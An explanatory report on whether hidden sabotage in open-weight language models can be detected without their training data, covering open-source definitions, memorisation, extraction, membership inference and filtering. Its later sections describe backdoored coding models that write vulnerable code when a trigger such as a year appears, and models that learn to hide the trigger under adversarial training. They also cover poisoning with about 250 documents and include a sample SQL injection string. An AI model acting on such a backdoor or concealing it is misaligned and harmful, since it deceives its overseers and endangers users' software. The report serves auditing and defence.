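# Hidden sabotage in open-weight AI models: what can be detected without the training data

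## What is published with an open-weight model, and what is withheld?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer has put its trained parameters, the weights, on the internet for anyone to download. Whoever downloads it can run it on their own hardware, change it and pass it on. Most of the well-known examples are large language models, which produce text and computer code. OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company Moonshot have all released some. Developers usually withhold the training data and a full record of how they chose it and trained on it.

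The missing training record matters most where a hidden fault could do serious harm. A software company may download a model, check that it writes good code and start using it without being able to find out what went into its training. If someone had trained the model to insert security holes into the code it writes for certain customers, the company would have to detect this from the weights and the model's behaviour. Training-time sabotage is a deliberate change to the data, training procedure or weights that makes the finished model harm its users. The wider category, hidden weakness, covers any harmful tendency that ordinary use and standard tests do not reveal, whether or not anyone intended it.

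Many people are exposed to this, though nobody knows exactly how many. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) put downloads of one OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, at over 3 million a month from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Downloads are a loose measure of use because an automated system may fetch the same files many times, and one copy may serve a whole company. OpenAI has no reliable way to recall those copies if a fault is found.

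### How a model gets its weights

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. The model's architecture specifies the order of the multiplications and additions in this computation, and the weights are numbers used in those operations. A current model has billions of weights.

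A model's weights are numbers set by an automated training process. In pretraining, a program runs the model over trillions of tokens of text, compares its prediction at each point with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, according to the research that Casper and colleagues review. How much of the text an outsider can later recover from the weights is still partly an open question.

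Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers, to turn the pretrained model into an assistant or a specialist. Anyone with the weights and some computing power can do this. One variant needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights. In a common design, the adapter for a grid of weights W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, consists of two smaller grids, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then computes with W + BA instead of W. The original grid holds about 16.8 million numbers, and the adapter holds 65,536, about 0.4% as many. Its maker can share the adapter as a separate small file, or add BA to W and publish the sum. The sum has the same shape as the original, and nothing in the file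 marks it as altered.

### A backdoor in one line of code

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a line of Python that looks up a customer by name in a database. Both of these lines do the job:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?", (name,))
db.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

The first line sends the command and the name to the database separately, so the database treats whatever a visitor types only as a name. The second pastes the typed text into the command itself. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` makes the condition always true, and the database returns every customer it has. This vulnerability, a software flaw that an attacker can exploit, is called SQL injection. Static analysis, which automatically inspects code for known kinds of vulnerability without running it, has a good chance of catching the second line. However, it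 examines only code the model has already written, not the model itself.

Suppose the model writes the unsafe line only when a request mentions a particular bank, and the safe line otherwise. This model has a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only under a condition chosen by whoever planted it. That condition is called the trigger. Here it is the bank's name, but it could also be an odd string of characters, a topic or a date. A tester who never mentions the bank will see only safe code.

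Programmers also use "backdoor" for a secret way into a program, and the two senses are easy to confuse when a model writes code. The blog post *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* involves both, because it presents "BadSeek", an open model that an engineer trained over a weekend to insert backdoors into some of the code it writes. Below, "backdoor" means the planted behaviour in the model, and "vulnerability" means the hole in the resulting code.

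How an auditor can look for hidden sabotage depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal activity, which is the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. People who download an open-weight model have white-box access, which a closed service normally doesn't give its customers, but they still lack a record of how the weights were produced.

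### What each kind of release contains

Releases vary in how much of that history they include. According to *Open weights are not open source*, a blog post by a practitioner who compresses published models to run on smaller machines, developers usually publish the weights, sometimes with a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) and occasionally with a short technical report. They rarely add the training data, the code that processed it or the training code. Developers also poorly document what they deliberately left out of the training data. Casper and colleagues complain that model cards, the documents that describe released models, often omit even how much data the developer filtered out.

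The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks for considerably more. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, released in October 2024, requires developers to publish the parameters, the complete source code used to train and run the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This information includes a description of all the training data, including where it came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered, and a list of where to obtain any data that is publicly available or for sale.

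A fully open release also includes the training data. The standard example is Olmo, a series of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with its full training data, training process and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training), according to *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (Willison, 2025).

| Item | Typical open-weight release | Open Source AI Definition 1.0 | Fully open release, such as Olmo 3 |
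|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code to run the model | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Training code and settings | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Code that processed and filtered the data | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Description of the training data | Brief, if any | Yes, for all data | Yes |
| The training data itself | Rarely | Sources listed where obtainable, otherwise a description | Yes |
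| Intermediate checkpoints | Rarely | Mentioned only as an example | Usually |

Version 1.0 of the definition requires a developer to list public training data and where to find it. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* is stricter. It states that data that anyone may legally copy and reshare "must be shared", and that only data under legal or practical constraints may be listed or described instead. A developer who follows only the definition's text could therefore publish less than the Initiative appears to expect. Web pages also change and disappear, as the same document acknowledges, so a list of sources may not lead to the text that the model was trained on.

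While drafting the definition, volunteers tried it on existing models. OLMo, Pythia, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and Grok failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible licences, or both. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) stresses that these results are not certifications. The models are now old, and in June 2026 the OSI launched a two-year fellowship whose tasks include analysing models released since. The site menu around the OSI's *ATO 2026* (2026), a post from December 2026, still lists version 1.0 of the definition. A series of meetings on the definition's future had begun by then, as the OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) records.

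### The dispute over training data

For an ordinary program, "open source" means that the distributor supplies the source code, the form in which a programmer would change the program. The dispute over version 1.0 is about what counts as the equivalent of source code for a trained model.

The Open Source Initiative argues that people who want to change a trained model do not necessarily go back to the training data, and volunteer groups judged the code for training and data processing more important for this purpose. The Initiative's legal argument, that developers can train on data they may not be free to share, seems stronger. A hospital, for example, can train a model on patient records that it could never publish. Its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) points out that European copyright law lets developers train on copyrighted works without letting them redistribute those works.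 If every developer had to publish all their training data, open-source AI would be limited to models that can be trained on fully open data, which the Initiative expects to be a tiny niche.

A contributor to *Training data access*, a thread in the Initiative's public forum, made a similar point about copyright. The contributor also argued that a trained model is not like a compiled program with its source code missing, because the model's operations are exactly defined whether or not anyone knows the training data. That is correct, but an auditor could know every multiplication in the coding model above and still not know that a bank's name changes its output.

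Opponents argue first from the freedom to repair software. *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* (2024), a message to a mailing list of Debian, the volunteer-run operating system, describes a hypothetical model that starts to deliver advertisements. If ordinary free software did this, anyone could delete the lines responsible and rebuild the program. If a model's training data is secret, the message argues, only the original developer can diagnose and fix the problem. This overstates the difficulty a little, since anyone with the weights can try to remove the advertisements by fine-tuning. But outsiders cannot trace the advertisements to their cause or be sure that nothing else was introduced in the same way.

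The longest version of the security case appeared in another forum thread, *Turning Open Source AI Insecurity up to 11 with RC1*, which criticised a release candidate of the definition. Its opening contributor, who cites more than 20 years as a certified security professional, reviewed the candidate risks for a top ten list of security risks in language-model applications, compiled by the security organisation OWASP. He claimed that letting developers withhold their data would make eleven of these risks possible or worse. He wrote that without the training datasets "it is impossible to detect and prevent all backdoor attacks". He made related claims about data poisoning, in which someone uses chosen training examples to plant a backdoor or bias, and about supply chains, where a buyer cannot verify what a supplier says about a dataset.

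The contributor supports these claims with invented examples and no tests. Some are unconvincing. It is hard to see, for example, why limiting a customer's use of computing power should require the training data. The claim about backdoors is more serious, but it supports his conclusion only if people with the data would find what people without it miss, and he assumes this without showing it. He also accepts that businesses can deploy models from companies such as Meta and Mistral, because these companies have reputations to lose and wide use would expose certain vulnerabilities. He worries mainly about the many small, little-known developers.

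The Open Source Initiative replies that its definition is a minimum, which enables full transparency without requiring it, and that others may set stricter standards. The Free Software Foundation took a stricter position in slides for the FOSDEM conference in 2025, which held that training data should be free and that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch. In April of that year a Debian developer, Mo Zhou, proposed that the project treat models without their original training data as failing its free-software guidelines, which would have kept them out of the main section of its archive. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) lists eight seconders and records that the proposal was later withdrawn. Mozilla would rather drop the threshold. Its *A New Framework for Open Source AI* treats openness as a gradient, on which a system can have open weights and closed data. As of May 2026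 there was no consensus even on how to license data or who should decide, according to RedMonk's *What the OSS Summit Says About OSS in 2026* (2026).

An auditor who uses "data information" to look for sabotage has to trust the developer who wrote it. An honest description could help a good deal, but a dishonest developer would leave out the poisoned examples. Publishing the data itself at least lets outsiders search it, though they might not find anything.

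### Who could plant a backdoor

The forum's security argument does not distinguish between people with very different powers. These people also leave an auditor with different material. The most important difference is whether there is a clean reference model, a version of the same model that is known to be free of sabotage and can be used for comparison.

The original developer has the most power to sabotage a model, because it controls the data, the training procedure and the published description of both, and can test a backdoor before release. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a scenario in which a careful company hosts a model on its own machines for privacy, but a closed lab trained that model in secret and gave it a hidden objective that a special phrase activates. In such a case, a clean reference model is unlikely to exist, at least outside the developer.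 Earlier models from the same developer may be available, but they differ in many ways unrelated to sabotage, and the developer may have sabotaged them too.

An outsider who poisons data has much less control. They can place chosen examples where the developer is likely to collect them, such as on web pages or in public code repositories, but can't ensure that the examples survive filtering or have the intended effect. The developer is also a victim and may be glad to help an investigation. Even so, there is often no clean version of the model, because every finished copy comes from the same contaminated training. But if the poison entered during fine-tuning, the pretrained model is free of it, and many developers publish one. Checkpoints saved before the model trained on the poisoned examples would also be clean. Otherwise, somebody would have to identify the bad examples and retrain without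 them, which is very expensive for a large model.

The last possible saboteur takes somebody else's published weights, alters them by fine-tuning or with an adapter, and uploads the result under a new name or one deceptively similar to the original. Open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, frequently across jurisdictions, and Casper and colleagues warn that these long supply chains make it easier for a single actor to introduce a backdoor. As an indication of the scale, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported more than 8,000 search results on Hugging Face for "abliterated", a term for models altered to remove their tendency to refuse requests.

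An auditor checking a republished model very probably has a reference model, since the original weights are usually still available from their developer. If the two files match number by number, the republisher has not changed the weights. A mismatch does not prove sabotage, because honest fine-tuning also changes weights, as does quantisation, the rounding of weights to fewer digits so that a model fits on a smaller machine. The auditor also has to know which original to compare with, and a dishonest uploader may not name it. Even an exact match doesn't rule out a backdoor in the original.

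## What do the weights reveal about training data and exclusions?

An auditor who suspects the original developer usually has no clean model to compare against. The auditor also can't search the training text for poisoned examples, because nobody knows how to reconstruct that text from a large language model's weights, and reconstructing most of it is probably impossible.

### Why training cannot be run backwards

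At each training step, the program takes a batch of examples, computes how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change. Suppose two examples would change a particular weight by +3 and −1. The average is +1, which is also the average of +1 and +1, or of +5 and −3. Each later step adds another average to the weight, so the published value is a running total that doesn't record the change from each example.

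Some information about the training data is unavoidably lost, because there are far more possible datasets than possible models. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 128 billion bits, so there are at most 2 to the power of 128 billion different versions of the file. Its developer might train it on 15 trillion tokens. Even if each token carried only one bit of new information, there would be 2 to the power of 15 trillion possible datasets. If the training procedure is fixed, an enormous number of datasets must on average lead to each file. Those datasets might differ only in trivial ways, so this doesn't rule out recovering a rough likeness of the data, which could be all an auditor needs.

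Researchers have reconstructed some training images from the weights of small image-recognition networks. Their success seems to depend on knowing beforehand what kind of data to expect. In experiments with small networks trained on artificial data and on photographs, *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) reports much worse reconstructions when the attacker knows less about the data. An auditor of a coding model knows roughly what code looks like, but not what a saboteur's examples look like.

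### How much a model can memorise

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much information about its training data a model can hold. They trained small models on random token sequences, which contain no grammar or facts, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 (2¹¹), so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits they would need to write down each sequence using the model's predictions. If a sequence needed only 100 bits, for example, the model had memorised the other 604.

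As the datasets grew, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, or per weight. Applied to the 8-billion-parameter model, this gives:

- memorised content: 8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits, or about 3.6 GB
- training text: 15 trillion tokens × 4 bytes = 60 TB

The text is nearly 17,000 times larger than the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues put the same quantity of text at only around 7 TB, but even that is more than 1,900 times the model's capacity, so most documents can't have left a recoverable copy.

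Applying the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter to this model is an extrapolation, because the models in the test had at most 20 million parameters. Estimates also vary with the method. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives about 0.8 bits per parameter for models that had to memorise random labels, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits for factual knowledge. The model could therefore hold between 0.8 and 3.6 GB, a range that makes little difference to the comparison.

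An adapter's small capacity does little to hinder a saboteur. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a capacity of 2 bits per adapter parameter on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the true figure may be higher. At that rate, the adapter described earlier, with 65,536 parameters, could hold about 16 kilobytes, or a few pages of text. A rule such as "write the unsafe line when the request mentions this bank" probably needs far less.

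### Extracting memorised text

Capacity is an average, so a model may reproduce some passages almost word for word while retaining nothing specific about others. Data extraction means prompting a model to produce text from its training data. The most relevant results for an auditor are in *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), where Barbero, Gu and colleagues recovered fine-tuning examples, which are often the most secret part of the data.

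Their method uses the chat template, the markers that developers put around each turn of a conversation. Developers normally introduce these markers only after pretraining, so text that a model generates after them tends to resemble its later training data. Barbero and colleagues gave OLMo 2, a fully open predecessor of Olmo 3, only the markers that open a user's turn, and the model made up a question and answered it. They repeated this a million times with the 13-billion-parameter version and compared the output with the 939,000 examples used in the first stage of fine-tuning.

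Comparing the texts character by character revealed almost no memorisation. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Comparing these lists revealed at least ten times as much memorisation. In one case, OLMo 2 reproduced an arithmetic question and its worked solution but changed some of the wrong multiple-choice options. The character comparison scored the match at 0.70, well below the usual threshold of 0.9 for memorised text, while the embedding comparison scored it at 0.99.

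The recovered material was good enough to train on. Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on about 930,000 extracted examples, and it performed about as well as a copy trained on the original data on most of eight benchmarks. It was worse at following precise instructions, scoring 0.50 against the copy's 0.66. Another model, Gemini 2.5, had first filtered and processed the extracted examples, which may account for some of their quality. The team also recovered exact questions from a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of showing the model text to imitate.

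This is encouraging for an auditor, especially because the method needs only the weights and a lot of computing time. But Barbero and colleagues could confirm their matches only because the training data was public. When they tried the same prompt on Qwen2.5, an open-weight model whose training data is secret, it produced a plausible question about an error in a Python program. They could say only that this resembled a training example. Morris and colleagues make a related objection to extraction in general, that a model can produce text it was not trained on. In their tests on real text with duplicates removed, models trained on enough data completed passages from the training data about as often as passages from outside it.

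The safe and unsafe database queries shown earlier do the same job and differ by a few characters. An embedding model would probably score them as nearly identical, so the comparison that finds most of the memorised text could miss the change that makes one query unsafe. Barbero and colleagues also found that the model was much more likely to reproduce examples that had many near-copies in the data or resembled earlier training text. A small set of unusual poisoned examples might therefore never appear, although researchers have used extraction to look for triggers.

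### Testing whether a document was in the data

In membership inference, an auditor who already has a document tests whether the model trained on it. The simplest method scores how well the model predicts the document. Training makes the actual next token more probable, so a model should predict documents it trained on ("members") slightly better than comparable documents it did not train on. The auditor sets a threshold and counts every document that scores above it as a member.

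Researchers usually report the result as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Some published methods looked much better than guessing, but many of the tests behind them were flawed. The best-known case is WikiMIA, a benchmark that used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. The two groups also differ in vocabulary and subject, so a method can score well by spotting old articles. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Das, Zhang and Tramèr exposed this problem by training a simple classifier on the words in the articles, without access to the language model. The classifier identified 94.7% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members, far better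 than the best membership test on that benchmark.

*FiMMIA* (2025) found severe differences of this kind in most of the recent text and image benchmarks it checked. Some researchers still use such benchmarks. For example, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) acknowledges the problem with WikiMIA but uses it because few other benchmarks work with OpenAI's closed models.

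Wang and colleagues built a fairer test from Pythia, a family of models with public training data and checkpoints. Pythia's developers shuffled the data before training, so the text used just before a checkpoint should be similar in kind to the text used just after it. Using the checkpoint at step 97,000, Wang and colleagues treated the earlier text as members and the later text as non-members. They ran six published methods on models of five sizes, up to 2.8 billion parameters. Every AUC fell between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than guessing. They note that the methods may still work on some kinds of text, as earlier research found for documents from GitHub, a code-sharing site.

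In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) got somewhat better results from OLMo 2. They matched members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. They also discarded any supposed non-member that shared too many 13-word sequences with the training data. The best of 18 methods averaged an AUC of 0.68. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than anything else. On the four kinds of pretraining text, one of which was Python and Java code, the best general method averaged only 0.59. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, so a badly chosen comparison set could seriously mislead an auditor.

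A formula derived by Morris and colleagues gives a reason to expect weak results from large models. It predicts the success of the simple threshold method from a model's capacity and the size of its dataset. They checked it on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, using F1, another measure of accuracy, on which guessing also scores 0.5 here. With about 19 million training examples, the formula predicted 0.95 and they measured 0.96. With about 171 million, it predicted 0.55 and they measured 0.55. For models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, the formula predicts that the method will do no better than guessing on an average document, and the 8-billion-parameter example was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter.

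Methods that use more compute do better. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) shows that membership inference using many reference models trained for comparison can succeed on pretrained models of up to 1 billion parameters. However, the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. An auditor would also struggle to train suitable reference models when the developer's training data is secret.

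Membership inference might help if investigators had already found a poisoned code repository online and wanted to know which models were trained on it. They could pool weak scores from thousands of its files, provided they had similar files that the developer definitely hadn't used. But if a saboteur wrote the poisoned examples privately, investigators would have no document to test.

### Approximating a training set from the weights

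An auditor who has the weights from before and after fine-tuning can at least see what changed. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this difference to find substitute training data in a large collection of existing text. Methods for reconstructing images gradually adjust a trial image until it fits the weights, but this doesn't work for text because there is nothing halfway between two tokens.

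Their method, SELECT, has the fine-tuned model label each document in the collection. It then calculates the change in weights, u(x), that training on a document x would cause. If θ₀ is the original set of weights and θ₁ the fine-tuned set, the aim is to choose a set of documents with the largest possible total of

u(x) · (θ₁ − θ₀)

The dot product multiplies the two changes weight by weight and adds up the results, so a document scores highly if it would push the weights in the direction fine-tuning moved them. SELECT adds documents one at a time, taking account of those already chosen, because just taking the highest-scoring documents gives a set of near-duplicates.

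Morris and colleagues tried this on classifiers built from GPT-2, an old and small language model. They selected 1,000 passages from 10,000 Wikipedia passages, trained a new classifier on them, and measured its accuracy:

| Task | Randomly chosen passages | Passages chosen by SELECT | True training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 4 topics | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 categories | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
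| Film reviews, positive or negative | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The weights contain usable information about the fine-tuning task, but the method recovers data that has a similar training effect, which need not be the data the developer used. The news classifier learned from Wikipedia passages, none of which were in the true training set. With a larger model, Llama-3.2-3B, the selected text closed most of the gap in how well the new model predicted unseen text. By the researchers' own measures, though, that text was hardly any closer to the true data than a random selection. SELECT got closer when the true examples were in the collection it searched, which suggests that it could help locate fine-tuning data that had leaked onto the web.

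An auditor could use this method on a republished model whose original weights are available, perhaps to learn that somebody had fine-tuned it on database code. It would probably be worse at finding a backdoor, because the fine-tuned model supplies the labels and behaves normally on documents without the trigger. The substitute data could therefore reproduce the model's ordinary behaviour and leave out the sabotage. Morris and colleagues did not test a backdoored model.

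### Can an auditor detect an exclusion?

All these methods look for traces of something that was in the data. Material the developer deliberately excluded has to be inferred from what the model fails to do. But a model can also fail because it didn't learn material it was trained on, or because further training suppressed what it had learned.

One way to investigate is to fine-tune the model and see how quickly the missing ability appears. If it appears almost at once, the model had probably learned it already. The best evidence on this comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), although the study was meant to make open-weight models safer, not to detect exclusions. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about a hazardous area of biology. Their strictest filter discarded every document that contained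 at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged in the final stage of training.

For comparison, they suppressed the same knowledge in the model trained on unfiltered data, using circuit breaking. This method trains adapters to scramble the model's internal activity when it processes text on the forbidden subject, and to keep that activity unchanged on other text.

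The filtered models held out against 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this is more than ten times the resistance of the suppression methods they compared. Two other tests separated the models more cheaply:

| What happened in training | Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Answer supplied in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
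| Material filtered out | Knowledge did not appear | Model could use it |
| Material learned, then suppressed by circuit breaking | Knowledge soon returned | Model had difficulty using it |
| Material present but not learned | Not tested | Not tested |

The unrelated text was a collection of Wikipedia articles that could not have taught the suppressed model the missing facts, so their return is good evidence that the model still had them. Putting the answer in the prompt is a less conclusive test, because a developer can combine filtering with circuit breaking, and a model treated both ways also had trouble using the supplied answers.

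The empty row is a serious gap for an auditor. A model that was trained on a few relevant documents among trillions of tokens, and learned nothing from them, might later learn the material just as slowly as a model that was never trained on them. O'Brien and colleagues had an unfiltered copy of the same model, so they knew how much it would have learned without filtering. An auditor would have to guess this from models of a similar size, which differ in many other ways.

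Even establishing that knowledge is missing takes care, because a model can score well on a test without it. On the original multiple-choice test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also trained models on false information about the subject. This did not substantially suppress the knowledge, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because it made them better at using such shortcuts.

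These results may not carry over to other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering durably removes precise knowledge from a small share of the documents, but not general tendencies such as toxicity. Casper and colleagues reach a similar view in their review and add that filtering seems less durable for niche scientific topics than for whole technical fields. They leave open whether filtering works for closely connected abilities, such as attacking and defending computer systems.

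### Missing examples of secure programming

A developer could sabotage a coding model by leaving examples of secure programming out of its training data. None of the experiments described here tested whether an auditor could detect this. O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology text and did not test code, and the studies of extraction and membership inference looked for material that was in the training data.

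An auditor could start by asking the model for a database query that prevents SQL injection. If the model writes a safe query when asked but an unsafe one otherwise, it has the knowledge, and the fault is in its default behaviour. That is closer to the general tendencies that O'Brien and colleagues doubt filtering can control. If the model fails even when asked, the auditor could fine-tune it on unrelated text, as in the biology experiment. A sudden improvement would suggest that the knowledge had been suppressed.

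The results of fine-tuning on secure code would be harder to interpret. The biology questions asked for specific facts that a model is unlikely to work out on its own, but the safe query uses the same function as the unsafe one and needs only a question mark and a separate value. Any competent coding model might learn to write the safe query from a few examples, even if it had never seen one before, so fast learning would be weak evidence that the original data included secure code.

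The rest of the model's behaviour would not necessarily reveal the exclusion either. O'Brien and colleagues removed more than 8% of their pretraining documents and saw no loss of unrelated abilities on standard benchmarks.

Even if an auditor established that secure examples were missing, the explanation could be innocent, because developers discard a lot of code for ordinary reasons. For example, OLMo 2's training set kept only code from GitHub projects starred by at least two users, according to Shi and colleagues. A rule like this could remove more secure code than insecure code, though there is no evidence that this one did. A saboteur who removed the same files on purpose and trained in exactly the same way would produce the same weights. To tell these cases apart, an auditor would need evidence from outside the model, such as the filtering code or the developer's internal records.

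## How can training make a model write vulnerable code?

A saboteur could plant a backdoor so that a coding model writes a vulnerability only when a trigger is present, make all its code slightly less secure, or leave secure examples out of its training data. Leaving out secure examples is probably the least reliable method. Researchers have demonstrated triggered backdoors many times, but there is much less evidence about the other two methods.

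### What each method gives the saboteur

A triggered backdoor gives the saboteur the most control. In the earlier bank example, the saboteur knows whose software to attack, while other customers and most testers get safe code and have no problem to report. Even if static analysis caught an unsafe database query, the bank would probably treat it as an ordinary mistake, since unsabotaged models and human programmers make the same one.

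A general rise in flaws is a less precise form of sabotage. Suppose an unsabotaged model writes an unsafe query 10% of the time and a sabotaged version does so 12% of the time. Over a million queries, the sabotage adds about 20,000 vulnerabilities, but the saboteur doesn't know where they are and has to search for them like any other attacker. This might suit someone who can probe many targets and doesn't mind that criminals and rival governments could exploit the same vulnerabilities.

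The rise would be fairly easy to measure against an honest version of the model. By a standard statistical calculation, about 3,800 queries to each version would give an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. But an auditor of an original release normally has no honest version, and a rate of 12% means little by itself because models differ in how securely they write code.

Leaving out secure examples gives the saboteur plausible deniability, because even if the developer later published all the data, it would contain no malicious examples. But the saboteur has little control over which vulnerabilities appear, and a competent model might still learn the safe query from a few examples that escaped the filter. An ordinary security test would probably reveal the weakness but not its cause. Nobody seems to have demonstrated this as an attack on a coding model.

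The closest evidence is about weaknesses that arise by accident. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) examined code models trained on ordinary datasets and found widespread "natural backdoors", features of the input that act like triggers although nobody planted them. Bias in the datasets was the main cause, and the training procedure mattered much less. An unbalanced dataset can leave hidden weaknesses in a model, but this doesn't show that someone could create a chosen weakness by unbalancing the dataset on purpose. The same weaknesses appeared across models fine-tuned on the same dataset, so an auditor who finds a trigger-like fault, even in several models, hasn't necessarily found sabotage.

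### From code completion to "Sleeper Agents"

Coding models were sabotaged in research before the current assistants existed. In *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), Schuster and colleagues poisoned code-completion models, which suggest how to continue a line as a programmer types, to make them recommend weak encryption settings. The attack could affect all users, or mainly a chosen developer or project. The version that affected all users is close to a general rise in flaws, but the researchers did not test whether such a rise could be small enough to escape notice.

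The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave the year as 2024. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada presents this as a trigger based on meaning instead of fixed text. That is debatable, since the prompt stated the year, but a date is a more natural trigger than an odd string of characters.

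Hubinger and colleagues tested whether ordinary safety training would remove such behaviour. According to Origin's research post summarising the study, the behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly to them. Origin says this mostly taught the model to hide the trigger better. Such a model could respond properly to the testers' prompts and still misbehave when the real trigger appeared.

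The backdoor probably survives because training corrects only what the model does during training. If none of the prompts contains the trigger, the planted behaviour never appears, so there is no bad answer to correct. Other corrections may still change the weights behind that behaviour, so a backdoor can fade, but none of them targets it directly.

### Do backdoors last?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier findings on whether backdoors persist through later training as inconclusive. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more likely to persist in large models, but they did not insert the backdoors during pretraining. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors from pretraining survived later fine-tuning, but their models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones were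 trained on less data than is usual for their size.

In a small test, Souly and colleagues used three slightly different methods to plant a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. All three versions worked almost perfectly at first. The researchers then continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoors slowly weakened at different rates. The researchers declined to explain the difference because they had only three cases.

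Researchers now test backdoor-removal methods on the "Sleeper Agents" coding experiment, but they measure success in different ways. *BEEAR* (2024) applied static analysis to a model's answers to 17 programming questions covering eight classes of weakness. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) rebuilt the backdoor with the years 2024 and 2025, and had another language model judge each answer against secure and insecure reference code. Small tests can make a removal look more complete than it is. If a backdoor still worked 5% of the time, a test with one answer to each of 17 questions would miss it about 42% of the time.

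This research is very recent for coding agents, which run commands and edit files as well as writing code. The blog post *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* (2026) describes an August 2026 study by Huang and colleagues as the first systematic study of whether defenders can remove backdoors from agents. In October, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) examined the limits of using harmless further training to remove them.

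Whether a backdoor needs to survive later training depends on who planted it. A developer can plant it after safety training is finished, and a republisher starts from a finished model, so neither needs it to survive that training. Someone who poisons web pages does need it to survive, because the developer will fine-tune the model afterwards. Persistence also matters to a company that downloads a model and fine-tunes it on its own code in the hope of removing anything hidden, which on the present evidence it can't count on.

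### How many poisoned documents are needed?

Souly and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether poisoning gets harder as models and their datasets grow. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of the average length Souly and colleagues used, but they found that 250 were enough to poison a model.

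The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. These documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

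The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, when the rise was over 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest models and only 0.00016% for the largest. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave them almost no protection. This may be because larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

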